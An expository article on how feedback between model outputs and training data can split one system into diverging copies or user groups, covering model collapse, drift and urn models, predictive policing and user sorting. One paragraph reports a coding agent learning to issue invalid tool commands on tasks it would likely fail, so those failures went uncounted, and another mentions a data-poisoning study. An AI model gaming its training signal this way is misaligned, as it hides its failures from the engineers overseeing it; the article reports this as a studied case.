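# How feedback between data and models can split one system into several

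## What a feedback loop is and what counts as a split

A data–model feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs or decisions change the data later used to train it or its successors. Credit-scoring models, recommender systems and language models can all be part of such loops. A loop can make a model better, worse or more uniform. It can also split a system, so that one model, or one group of people using the same model, becomes several that no longer resemble each other.

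Suppose a software company makes two copies of a model that completes programmers' code, one for a bank and one for a games studio. Every few hours, the company retrains each copy on the suggestions its users kept. The bank's programmers keep long, heavily commented code, while the studio's programmers keep short code and delete the comments, so each copy comes to suggest more of what its users keep. After some months, the two copies answer the same request differently.

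Most of this setup already exists. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the code editor Cursor retrains its completion model on the suggestions that users accept or reject. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and one round of deployment and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that a new version of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can go out every five hours. The team measures, among other things, whether the agent's edits persist in the user's codebase. The separate copies are hypothetical, since the company was then only exploring versions tailored to particular organisations.

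### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the loop has four steps. The model generates an output or makes a decision. A filter, which may be a user who keeps or deletes a suggestion or a program that checks answers, lets only some results through. The operator collects those results, along with any record of how people reacted. Then the operator retrains the model and deploys it, which completes one generation.

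Jain gives a simplified reward that shows how the filter affects the model. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. If 40% of the bank's programmers would accept a suggestion but only 10% of the studio's would, the same rule teaches the bank's copy to show it and the studio's copy to withhold it. Once a copy withholds a suggestion, it gets no more evidence about whether its users would want it.

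Filters can have unintended effects. Composer's engineers at first discarded every example in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. According to Jackson and colleagues, the agent then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never counted against it. The engineers stopped this by scoring invalid commands as failures.

A system has a feedback loop when its decisions affect its future data, so retraining alone does not create one. A lender that learns about repayment only from the people it lent money to has a loop. If the same outcomes entered the dataset whatever the lender decided, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, would count no feedback through the model. They also describe loops that run through people. For example, speech recognition products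 work less well for non-native speakers, who may stop using them. The training data then come from native speakers, and the products get even worse for everyone else. In other loops, the decision changes a person's opinions, their measured features (such as a credit score) or the outcome the model was predicting.

A compact notation helps in comparing two copies. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, separates a fitting step, which is deterministic, from a sampling step, which is random, and writes the loop as

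$$P_k = \Phi(P_{k-1}, \xi_k).$$

Here $P_k$ is the distribution of outputs after k rounds, $\Phi$ is the whole procedure of sampling and fitting, and $\xi_k$ is the sampling randomness in that round. Two copies with the same start and the same $\Phi$ still draw different $\xi_k$, and the random change that results is called drift. The bank and the studio also use different filters, so their $\Phi$ differs, and the change this causes is called selection. Drift and selection can produce similar-looking results, so they are often hard to tell apart.

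### Three training regimes

A loop's effect depends heavily on what else goes into the training set. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) distinguishes four such "data cycles", and other authors classify them differently, but three regimes cover most cases.

With *synthetic data only*, each generation trains only on the output of the one before, so nothing keeps the model close to where it started.

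With *synthetic data mixed with fresh real data*, every round adds new material from outside the loop. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the mixture as (1 − λ) parts human data to λ parts model output, so λ = 1 is the synthetic-only loop. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found that with enough fresh real data the end state does not depend on where the model started. Two copies that have diverged should therefore converge again if they draw on the same source. But the bank's copy and the studio's copy get real reactions from different populations, and a steady supply of those would keep the copies different.

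With *accumulating data*, the original real data stay in the training set and each generation adds its output. If every batch is as large as the first, the tenth model trains on 10% real data and the hundredth on 1%. Yet Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that, for a sequence of linear models, the error stays below a fixed bound however many generations follow, whereas it grows without limit when new data replace old. This also limits how far copies can separate, though a small lasting gap remains possible. If two models each stay within some distance of the original, they cannot be more than twice that distance from each other.

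Which regime is realistic depends on the loop. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the synthetic-only regime poorly represents how companies pretrain large models, because existing internet data remains available after each training run. Rapid retraining on user feedback doesn't fit neatly into any of the three regimes. Cursor, for example, wants each update to use data from the current version of the model, so the outputs in the training set are almost completely replaced every round, but the users' verdicts on them are real.

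Synthetic data is not harmful in itself. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model learns only from stable sources.

### Three kinds of split

A split is a lasting separation into parts that differ more from each other than each varies within itself. A difference alone is not enough, because two copies of a model will nearly always differ a little. The distance between the parts should also persist or grow over the generations, the spread within each part should shrink, and the separation should survive a small disturbance. The ratio of distance to spread is not a sufficient test, because if two copies differ only slightly and each loses all its variety, the ratio goes to infinity while the copies remain practically the same.

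A split *between modes* happens within one model's outputs. A mode is a cluster of similar outputs that the model gives high probability. To test for a split, researchers can give each generation of the model the same request many times, sort the answers into clusters, and track the gaps between clusters and the spread within them. They then disturb the system by adding a small batch of in-between answers to the next training set. If the gap fills and stays filled, there was no split.

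Alemohammad and colleagues retrained an image model only on its own handwritten digits, and found that whether the digits stayed distinct depended on how they sampled its outputs. When they sampled without bias, the ten clusters, one per digit, drifted and eventually merged into one, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. When they favoured typical, high-quality images, the digits stayed legible, but variety shrank towards a single version of each digit. The ten clusters were already in the real data, so this second method sharpened an existing division rather than creating a new one.

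A split *between user groups* concerns who uses or sees what. It can be tracked by each group's shares of use across the available models, or by the overlap in what the groups see. The disturbance is to move a few users to the other model and watch whether they go back. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) mathematically analyses a case in which users shift towards the model that makes fewer errors on people like them, while each model retrains on its current users. In the speech recognition example, however, if non-native speakers leave and have no other product to go to, they have been shut out, and there is no second part to compare.

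A split *between lineages* separates one copy of a model and its successors from another copy and its successors. The test is to ask both copies the same questions, then compare two answers from different copies with two answers from the same copy. The disturbance is to give each copy a small batch of the other's training data before the loops continue.

These splits can occur separately. The bank and the studio never chose their copies, so their lineages could split without users sorting themselves. If programmers could switch freely between copies, users might also split into groups, and that split would then feed back into the lineages.

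### Model collapse, and why it is compatible with splitting

Much of what researchers know about these loops comes from work on model collapse, roughly the loss of variety and accuracy when models repeatedly train on model output. Two groups drew attention to the problem with preprints in 2023. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published their work in *Nature* in July 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare events, from late collapse, when it converges on something with little resemblance to the original data and often with much less variance. They trace both to errors that compound over generations and come from finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training procedures. The other group, Alemohammad and colleagues, called the condition Model Autophagy Disorder,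 by analogy with mad cow disease.

The term has since taken on several meanings, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some concern an increase in error on real data, which may be any increase, a catastrophic one, or growth without bound. Others concern a change in the shape of the output distribution, such as vanishing variance or lost tails, and one concerns a change in how much extra data help. The choice of definition can determine whether a result counts as collapse. In one experiment with real data retained, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because it had stopped rising.

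The definition that matters most for splits is vanishing variance, which describes what happens within a lineage but not where the lineage ends up. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a very simple language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from its frequency in the training data. When trained only on synthetic data, the model always ends up producing a single token, and the chance that it is a given token equals that token's probability in the original data.

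Suppose the original model answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Every lineage eventually settles on one answer. Two independent lineages have a 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, chance of settling on different answers, after which they disagree every time. A settled answer also tends to survive small disturbances. If someone reintroduces "no" at 1% in a lineage that has settled on "yes", the same theorem gives a 99% chance that "no" disappears again.

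An average over many lineages doesn't show this, because the overall proportions stay at 60 to 40, as at the start, even though each model now gives only one answer. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues on related grounds for judging the outcome of a single chain of training runs, since a developer gets one chain and not the average of thousands.

Continuous data behave similarly. Shumailov and colleagues proved that repeatedly fitting a bell curve to samples from the previous fit shrinks the variance to zero, while the expected distance from the original grows without bound. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute that growth to the wandering of the mean, not to the lost tails. Ott adds that in any single run the distance settles at a finite value, which implies that the average grows because of rare runs that stray far. Each lineage shrinks to a different point. A split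 is not inevitable, however, because copies that exchange data, or whose users all prefer the same answer, may well collapse onto the same point.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof shows what must follow from stated assumptions, and it can isolate a cause. The result on tokens, for example, requires only finite samples. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, also want formal models to anticipate effects that nobody has yet observed and to test interventions on paper. The weak points are the assumptions and, less obviously, the timescale. In the simplest model of collapse, the expected number of generations before all variety disappears grows with the size of the dataset. Taking that model at face value for all public text, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing anything.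 But Seddik and colleagues point out that any one context may have few examples, in which case collapse could come quickly for that context. Both can be right, because a model might keep its overall variety for a very long time and still settle early on a fixed answer to some rarely asked question.

Controlled experiments with trained models can run an exact copy of the system again from the same start with different random numbers, which is almost never possible outside the laboratory. Shumailov and colleagues ran each of their language experiments five times in this way. Such experiments are small, however. Their model had 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the loops usually last around ten generations or fewer. The filter is also artificial or missing, which is a serious gap if selection by users drives a split. Jackson and colleagues cite the difficulty of simulating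 users as a main reason for training on real ones.

Experiments on people can establish that a system caused a change. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Twitter gave some users a personalised timeline and others a chronological one. The study found that personalisation substantially amplified political messages, and that it amplified those of mainstream right-wing parties more than those of the left. Such an experiment measures how a recommender affects what people see, but it does not follow the loop through repeated retraining. Outsiders can rarely run one because it requires access to the platform.

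Field observation covers real users, scale and stakes, but causes are hard to establish. Two groups that see different things may have wanted different things beforehand. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that the available data typically record what users chose but not the recommendations that came before, and that researchers do not know how often platforms retrain. They ask for records of what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how those reactions entered the next round of training. To study a split between lineages, someone would also have to keep the old versions of each copy, so that all of them could be given the same questions.

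## Theory: chance separates identical copies

Two identical copies of a model can come to behave differently even if everyone treats them the same. Suppose the software company gives its two copies to two teams of programmers with identical habits, and neither team filters the output. At first, each copy places half of its comments above the line of code and half beside it, and neither placement is better. The company repeatedly retrains each copy on 100 comments that copy has just written. Eventually each copy will use only one placement, and there is a 50% chance that the two copies use different ones.

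Two models from probability theory describe how chance can separate identical copies of a system. The Wright–Fisher model fits a loop in which each generation's output replaces the previous training data. The Pólya urn fits a loop that keeps all the data it has collected. Copies separate in both models, but in the urn the separation usually stops before it is complete.

### Drift when new data replace old

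Biologists use the Wright–Fisher model to study how gene variants spread or vanish when each generation is a random sample of the last. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies it to models that train on model output. The paper represents a model's knowledge as a list of items with probabilities, where an item can be a fact, a skill or a habit. A child model receives n random samples of its parent's output and adopts the frequencies in them. If the parent places 50% of its comments above the line, the child's 100 samples might include 54 of them. The child then starts from 54%, and nothing pulls its own child back towards 50%.

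Population geneticists measure variety by the chance that two independent draws differ, which they call heterozygosity:

$$H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of item i. With two equally common placements H is 0.5, and once one of them has taken over, H is 0. On average, variety shrinks by the same factor in every generation:

$$E[H_t] = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t.$$

This is because each of a child's answers traces back to one training example. With probability 1/n, two answers trace back to the same example, so they must agree. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the parent, which differ as often as any two of the parent's answers do.

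Two answers taken from different copies still differ with an average probability of $H_0$, however many generations have passed. This is because the copies have shared no training examples since they separated, and random sampling leaves an item's expected frequency unchanged. Each copy's answers become more consistent, but agreement between copies does not increase on average. Across a large set of copies, all the variety lost within lineages becomes differences between them.

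The fixation index is the share of total variety that lies between lineages. For a large set of copies the total stays at $H_0$, so the index is

$$F_t = 1 - \frac{E[H_t]}{H_0} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t.$$

With n = 100 and an even start, the averages develop as follows.

| Generation | Two answers from the same copy differ | Two answers from different copies differ | Fixation index |
|---|---|---|---|
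| 1 | 49.5% | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 45% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 18% | 50% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 50% | 99% |

The 63% comes from comparing variety within copies with variety between them. Using the pooled answers of just two copies as the total would give about 46%, because half of the random pairs in that pool come from the same copy.

A single lineage changes more abruptly than these averages suggest. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) plots 25 runs of 100 samples per generation, all starting with a variant at 20%, and each run ends with the variant at either 0 or 100%. When two variants start at 50% each, a standard approximation puts the average time until one is lost at about 1.4n generations, or roughly 140 in the comment example.

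The chance that the copies end up different depends on how balanced the start was. The calculation that gave a 48% chance of lasting disagreement for a 60–40 start gives 50% for an even start, 32% when one variant starts at 20%, and only 2% when it starts at 1%. Drift therefore usually leads both copies to the same variant if there is a clear favourite. Copies almost always end up different when there are many alternatives and no favourite. For example, if 1,000 items begin equally common, two copies have a 99.9% chance of settling on different ones.

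Real networks don't copy frequencies exactly. In Gilestro's tests, two kinds of text-like sequence model spread some probability onto items they had never seen and lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts. An image model concentrated probability on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than predicted. Gilestro reproduced both results by adding one adjustable bias to the copying step, so the Wright–Fisher model seems a reasonable baseline, though not a forecast for any particular network. If two copies tend to spread probability in the same way, they will presumably stay more similar than they would under drift alone.

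### Drift in bodies of text

The same mathematics applies to a text corpus that models partly rewrite. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, considers a corpus of fixed length. In each generation, a model fitted to the current corpus replaces a random fraction α of it with new words. In the simplest version, the model captures only how common each word is. Riis proves that, for any α, a word's chance of eventually taking over the whole corpus is again its starting share, and that it otherwise dies out.

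The replacement fraction α affects only the speed of separation. The random variation per generation is proportional to α(2 − α), so replacing a quarter of the corpus still produces 44% of the drift of replacing all of it, because the choice of which old words to keep is itself a random sample. Riis also gives a variant that blends the old frequencies, unchanged, with those of a new batch. In this variant the variation is proportional to α², so giving the new batch a weight of one quarter produces only about 6% of the drift. Two companies that each kept three quarters of their old data could therefore see their copies separate at very different speeds, depending on whether they sampled the old data or kept its frequencies unchanged.

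Riis demonstrated the loss by running the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. After 12 generations of full replacement, the Doyle corpus retained 47% of its distinct words, Austen's 45% and Darwin's 41%. Only 17% to 21% of three-word sequences survived. When each generation replaced only a quarter of the text, 83% to 86% of the words survived.

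These runs measure what a corpus loses but not whether separate runs lose the same things. Riis's formula gives an idea of that. A word that occurs once in a large corpus has a 37% chance of vanishing in one full replacement. If two teams start with the same corpus and rewrite it independently, the chance that exactly one of them still has the word after one generation is 47%. Most such differences are temporary, because a word this rare will almost certainly vanish from both corpora eventually. The lasting differences concern alternatives that were both common at the start.

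The same pattern is more welcome when the rare items are errors. Riis added unusual spellings to Austen's text at a rate of 0.5%, and the loop reduced their number while the standard spellings became more common. In such a case, separate copies would nearly always settle on the same spelling. The loop also removed good rare words, because nothing in it distinguishes them from mistakes.

According to Suresh and colleagues, the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to the word's original count. Their lower bound on the chance that a word survives k generations is $1 - e^{-c/k}$, where c is that count. A word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 generations, but the bound guarantees a word that occurs ten times only about a 10% chance. Two copies will therefore barely diverge in their common habits after a few rounds of retraining on a large corpus.

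Drift can also stop if the training set grows. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* treats retraining as a random walk whose steps get shorter as samples get larger. When the model estimates an average, its final error is the sum of $1/n_t$ over all generations, where $n_t$ is the sample size in generation $t$. The sum stays finite if $n_t$ grows fast enough, for example in proportion to $t^{1+c}$ for any fixed $c > 0$. The same sum determines how far identical copies separate. If the training set starts at 100 samples and doubles each generation, the fixation index levels off at about 2%. If it grows by 100 samples each generation, the index keeps rising towards 100%, but reaches only about 13% after a million generations.

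### How much real data keeps copies together

Growing data sets slow the random walk, whereas real data pull the copies back towards a common source. Gilestro adds m fresh real samples to the n inherited ones in each generation, always from the same unchanging distribution with variety $H^*$. Variety within a lineage then no longer falls to zero but settles at

$$H_{eq} = H^* \cdot \frac{m(2n + m - 1)}{n + 2nm + m^2}.$$

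When m is much smaller than n, this is close to $H^* \cdot 2m/(2m+1)$. The missing part is the fixation index:

$$F \approx \frac{1}{2m + 1}.$$

With one real sample per generation, a third of the variety is between lineages, and with ten, about 5% is. In the comment example with ten real samples, two answers would differ 47.6% of the time if they came from the same copy and 50% of the time if they came from different copies, a gap a user would hardly notice. Gilestro's simulations, with 1,000 items and 100 separate lineages, matched the formula for variety to within 0.5%.

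Ten real samples have the same effect in a training set of two million as in one of 200, because n drops out. Tracing two answers from one copy back through the generations again shows why. At each step, the chance that they meet in the same training example is about 1/n, and the chance that one of them leads to a real sample is about 2m/n. The answers agree if they meet first, but if one reaches a real sample first, they are as unrelated as two answers from different copies. The odds that they meet before either reaches a real sample are 1 to 2m for any n, because a larger training set makes both events rarer in the same proportion.

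Conservation biologists have long used the same rule, recommending about one migrant per generation between separated populations, whatever the population size. Gilestro sees the rule again in a data-poisoning experiment, where about 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest. An earlier study by Kazdan and colleagues also found that the number of real samples predicts collapse better than their share of the data.

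The rule gives the level at which the loop settles, but the time to get there does depend on n and is roughly n/(2m + 1) generations. With ten real samples, that is about ten generations for 200 inherited samples and about 95,000 for two million. In the second case, copies that start out identical would stay nearly identical for any realistic number of rounds. The rule is also limited to which items survive and in what proportions. Gilestro notes that for minimising squared prediction error in a regression, the best share of real data is about 60%, because every sample then counts equally towards the error.

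Copies can also differ greatly in rare items even when the fixation index is low. An item with frequency p appears in a batch of m real samples with probability about $1 - e^{-mp}$. If one real example in 10,000 contains some skill, a batch of ten samples per generation will include it once in a thousand generations on average. Between those generations, one copy may have the skill while another lacks it. Even with m = 10,000, the skill appears in only 63% of batches, and a single example can still be lost at the next sampling step. Gilestro therefore recommends setting the budget by the rarest item the operator needs to keep.

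Real data preserves more of a topic's rare items when it is concentrated on that topic. In one simulation, Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of using the same amount of real data. Using it all on a single topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading it over all ten preserved 7%. An operator who wants two copies to keep the same rare skill should therefore give both of them real examples of that skill.

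Under a steady supply of real data, each copy keeps wandering around the common source, whereas copies in isolated loops split permanently. A copy that now favours comments above the line may later favour the other placement, so the direction of the difference between copies changes over time, even though the typical distance between them persists.

### The urn: early luck in accumulated data

Many loops never discard their data. The classic model of such a loop is an urn of red and black balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so each red draw makes further red draws more likely. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) explains that the share of red balls converges to a random value, without either colour taking over completely. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0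 and 100% is equally likely.

The share settles because new balls change it less and less. *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) points out that with n balls in the urn, the next one can change the share by only about 1/n. The third ball in such an urn moves the share of red from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the thousandth moves it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. In simulations in *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), five urns with the same start each level off within 1,000 draws, at five different shares that the first few draws largely determined.

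*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn to model a police force that plans patrols from its own crime records. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each record from A is a red ball, and each record from B is a black ball. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area it represents. The officer adds another ball of that colour only if they find a crime there.

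Suppose first that the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either area. The process is then an ordinary Pólya urn, slowed down by the days without crime. The long-run share of patrols in A follows the distribution Beta($n_r$, $n_b$), where $n_r$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. It is centred on the starting share and narrows as the starting record gets longer. The standard deviation of the final share is 11 percentage points with ten old records from each area, and 3.5 with 100 from each.

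Two cities with the same crime and the same records can thus end up with different patrols purely by chance. Neither city's data would reveal the mistake, because if 70% of patrols go to A, then 70% of recorded crimes will come from A, as forecast. An officer who chose an area by tossing a fair coin every day would soon discover that the two areas were alike.

The outcome changes if the areas differ even slightly. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of patrols in B then goes to 100% with probability 1. The extra crime in B produces extra records, which bring extra patrols, and nothing counteracts this. Two nearly identical areas therefore receive very different treatment. But two cities with these same rates end up in the same wrong state, so a small difference in rates eventually removes the differences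 between cities that are due to luck.

The eventual outcome can take a very long time to appear. In this urn, the number of records from A grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number from B. If both areas start with 100 records, A will typically still have about 30% of the total when B has a million. With rates this close, early luck would be the main influence on the record counts over any period that a police force could observe.

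### Reports from residents and a correction

Police records also contain crimes that residents report, which reach the file wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues add these to the urn with a weight $w_r$, and give crimes that the officer discovers a weight $w_d = 1 - w_r$. If reports and discoveries both follow the true crime rates, the share of patrols in A converges to

$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - \lambda^*\kappa}.$$

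Here $\lambda^*$ is A's true share of the crime, and κ is the total weight of the reports divided by the weighted difference in discovered crime, B minus A. A large κ means that reports dominate. With equal weights and rates of 10% and 11%, A should get 47.6% of patrols and gets 46.4%, so a small bias has replaced the runaway. The bias grows with the difference between the areas. Ensign and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, since a forecast is only useful where areas differ.

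Reports do more to keep identical copies together than the remaining bias suggests. If they have any weight, the final share is fixed rather than random, so two cities with the same true rates will converge on the same patrols, though slowly if reports count for little. In the Wright–Fisher model, by contrast, a small, constant supply of real samples always leaves some separation. The urn avoids this because it averages the reports over its whole history, so their random errors cancel out.

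Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the records rather than the forecasting program. If the officer visits A on 90% of days and B on the other 10%, A will have far too many records, so the force should discard 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. In the urn, this means drawing another ball after each discovery and adding the new record only if that ball has the other colour. The two areas then gain records in proportion to their crime rates, and the share of patrols converges to the correct one. Survey statisticians similarly weight each person in inverse proportion to their likelihood of entering the sample. The force need not discard residents' reports, because they do not depend on patrols.

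Ensign and colleagues tested this with data from the two regions of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime, which had 609 and 379 past incidents. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the region with more recorded crime should get 56.7% of patrols. When they simulated the urn over 1,000 days using only discovered crimes, that region ended up with all the patrols. When reports had equal weight, its share was much closer to the right value but still wrong; the formula above gives about 60%. With the correction, the simulated shares settled around the right value.

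They also ran the loop with PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime as if each incident made others nearby more likely for a while, like the aftershocks of an earthquake. They repeated a one-year simulation 300 times from the same historical data. Patrol shares varied greatly between the runs, a separation between identical copies that no one could observe in a single real city. After the correction, the shares still fluctuated, but around the right value.

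All of this assumes that discovered and reported crimes reflect the true rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If so, their correction may fail. Their model also has only two areas and includes no details about a crime beyond the fact that it happened.

Later simulations relax some of these assumptions. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Chapman and colleagues in which crime was uniformly random across a map. PredPol still produced clear hotspots within 48 simulated days, but none formed when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues caution that the simulated police could cover only the ten top-ranked regions, so scarce patrols may have contributed to the hotspots.

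In their own study, Semsar and colleagues used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of policing with 40 or 400 officers. Patrols became more concentrated over time under PredPol, but also under the older practice of sending officers to recent hotspots, so the loop does not require a sophisticated forecast. In some settings patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier work on Oakland. The researchers averaged 20 runs for each setting, which makes the general tendency clearer but hides how much individual runs differed by chance alone.

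### Replacing data or keeping it

The fixation index allows a direct comparison between the two models. Under Wright–Fisher drift without real data, it always goes to 1. Among Pólya urns with equal rates and the same start, it goes to

$$F = \frac{1}{n_r + n_b + 1}.$$

An urn that starts with two balls reaches one third, and one that starts with 20 reaches about 5%, the same values that drift produces with one and ten real samples per generation. So a loop that keeps its data needs plenty of real data only at the start, while one that replaces its data needs new real data in every generation. The urn's copies also stop moving, whereas drifting copies with real data keep changing places.

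Under drift, chance matters as much in the last generation as in the first, until one variant has replaced the others. The starting frequencies affect the odds, but past generations influence the future only through the current frequencies. In an urn, early draws stay in the record, so each later draw changes the proportions less. Someone who wants to bring two urn-like systems back together must therefore act early or add a great deal of data, while a modest batch can still change the course of two small drifting systems after many generations.

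Generative models that accumulate their own output behave much like urns, provided they sample without bias. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that adds each output to its training set and refits. If its fitting errors average out, the model drifts only a finite distance from its starting point, and a larger original dataset makes that distance smaller. Two copies that start with the same large dataset would therefore stay close to each other.

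This result depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it chooses an output. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If a model assigns 60% to one answer and 40% to another, it will give the first answer 69% of the time at T = 0.5. That answer then becomes more common in the training data, and the next round increases its share further. Marchi and colleagues prove that an accurate model sampled at any temperature below 1, even slightly below, eventually concentrates on very few outputs. At any temperature above 1, it eventually produces all its surviving outputs about equally often.

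For two copies, a high temperature should mostly work against a split, since both flatten towards the same even mixture. A low temperature can prevent a split or cause one. If both copies begin with the same clear favourite, they will probably both end up with it. If two answers begin level, chance gives one of them a small early lead in each copy, which may differ between the copies, and sharpening increases that lead until only the leading answer remains.

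Real systems often fall between the urn and the Wright–Fisher model because they keep data for a limited time. In simulations by Ensign and colleagues, PredPol trained on the previous 180 days of records. Such a system accumulates records like an urn until the window is full, after which new records replace old ones. Each area's share of the records then keeps drifting. If the areas are equal and no data arrives from outside the loop, chance can eventually leave one area with all the records, as in the Wright–Fisher model. A longer window delays this, but only independent data or a correction for where the system collected its data prevents it.

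## Theory: users and models sort each other

In the examples so far, programmers used whichever copy the company gave them. If they can switch, a small difference between two copies can grow. The programmers who prefer one copy move to it, their data make it suit them better, and more programmers like them follow. Chance may create the first difference, but the loop can then continue without it.

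Dean, Curmei and colleagues analyse this process in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*. They divide users into groups. A group can be a section of the population, a single person or a kind of task, since people might take creative writing to one language model and homework questions to another. In each round, groups shift some of their use towards the models that serve them better, and each model then retrains without data on who belongs to which group.

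The analysis rests on a quantity called total risk. Let $\mathcal{R}_i(\theta_j)$ be the risk of group i under model j, meaning the average loss (a numerical penalty for errors) when a model with parameters $\theta_j$ serves that group. If group i makes up a share $\beta_i$ of all users and gives a share $\alpha_{ij}$ of its use to model j, total risk is

$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{total}}(\alpha, \Theta) = \sum_i \sum_j \beta_i\, \alpha_{ij}\, \mathcal{R}_i(\theta_j).$$

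The average loss over everyone's use of every model never rises. When users switch to a better model, the models themselves don't change, so the average falls. When the models retrain, users stay where they are, and each model reduces the average loss on its own users. Nobody has to coordinate or know the average loss. A particular group can still do worse for a while, because a model that retrains on new users may fit its earlier users less well.

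### A worked example

Suppose half of the programmers want long comments and half want short ones. A number θ describes the style of each copy of the model, with +1 for long comments and −1 for short, and the loss is the squared distance between θ and what the user wants. Two copies start with θ near 0. By chance, copy A has 55% of the long-comment group and 45% of the short-comment group, and copy B has everyone else.

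Full retraining moves each copy to the average of what its users want, which is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. For the long-comment group, A's loss is now 0.9² = 0.81 and B's is 1.1² = 1.21. Dean, Curmei and colleagues use a rule called multiplicative weights to describe how users switch between models. A group multiplies its share of use for each model by $e^{-\gamma \mathcal{R}}$, where γ measures how strongly users respond to quality, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

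With γ = 1, the 0.4 difference in loss multiplies the odds that a long-comment programmer uses A by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. The odds rise from 1.22 to 1.82, so 65% of long-comment programmers now use A. The sorting is faster in the next rounds because the copies differ more.

| Rounds of switching | A's share of the long-comment group | A's style after retraining | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
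| 0 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Copy B changes the same way in the opposite direction. While the imbalance is small, each round multiplies it by about 1 + 2γ, so it triples when γ = 1. Starting at 50.1% would delay the split by only about four rounds. Less responsive users would also delay the split but not prevent it.

The copies split only if they start with different mixes of users. If A began with 55% of each group, both copies would retrain to 0, and no user would have a reason to switch.

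### Why stable states are segmented

At the end of the example, each group uses only one model, an outcome called a segmented allocation. Dean, Curmei and colleagues prove that every stable equilibrium is segmented, apart from one fragile exception. The proof assumes that users and models would each eventually reach their best option if the other side did not change.

The proof looks at how low total risk could go for a given allocation if every model retrained perfectly:

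$$F(\alpha) = \min_{\Theta} \mathcal{R}^{\text{total}}(\alpha, \Theta).$$

For any fixed set of models, total risk is linear in the allocation, so its graph is a straight line or a plane. At each allocation, F takes the lowest value among all these graphs. This makes F concave, meaning that between any two allocations its graph never dips below the straight line joining its values there. In the example, if A has a share a of one group and 1 − a of the other, F = 4a(1 − a). Its graph is a hill that peaks at 1 when the groups are evenly mixed and falls to 0 when they are fully separate.

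A system that keeps lowering its total risk moves down the hill and can only come to rest at the edge. With more groups and models, the possible allocations form a many-dimensional solid whose corners are the segmented allocations. F is also concave along every face and edge of this solid, so the same reasoning applies on each face, and the system can only come to rest at a corner.

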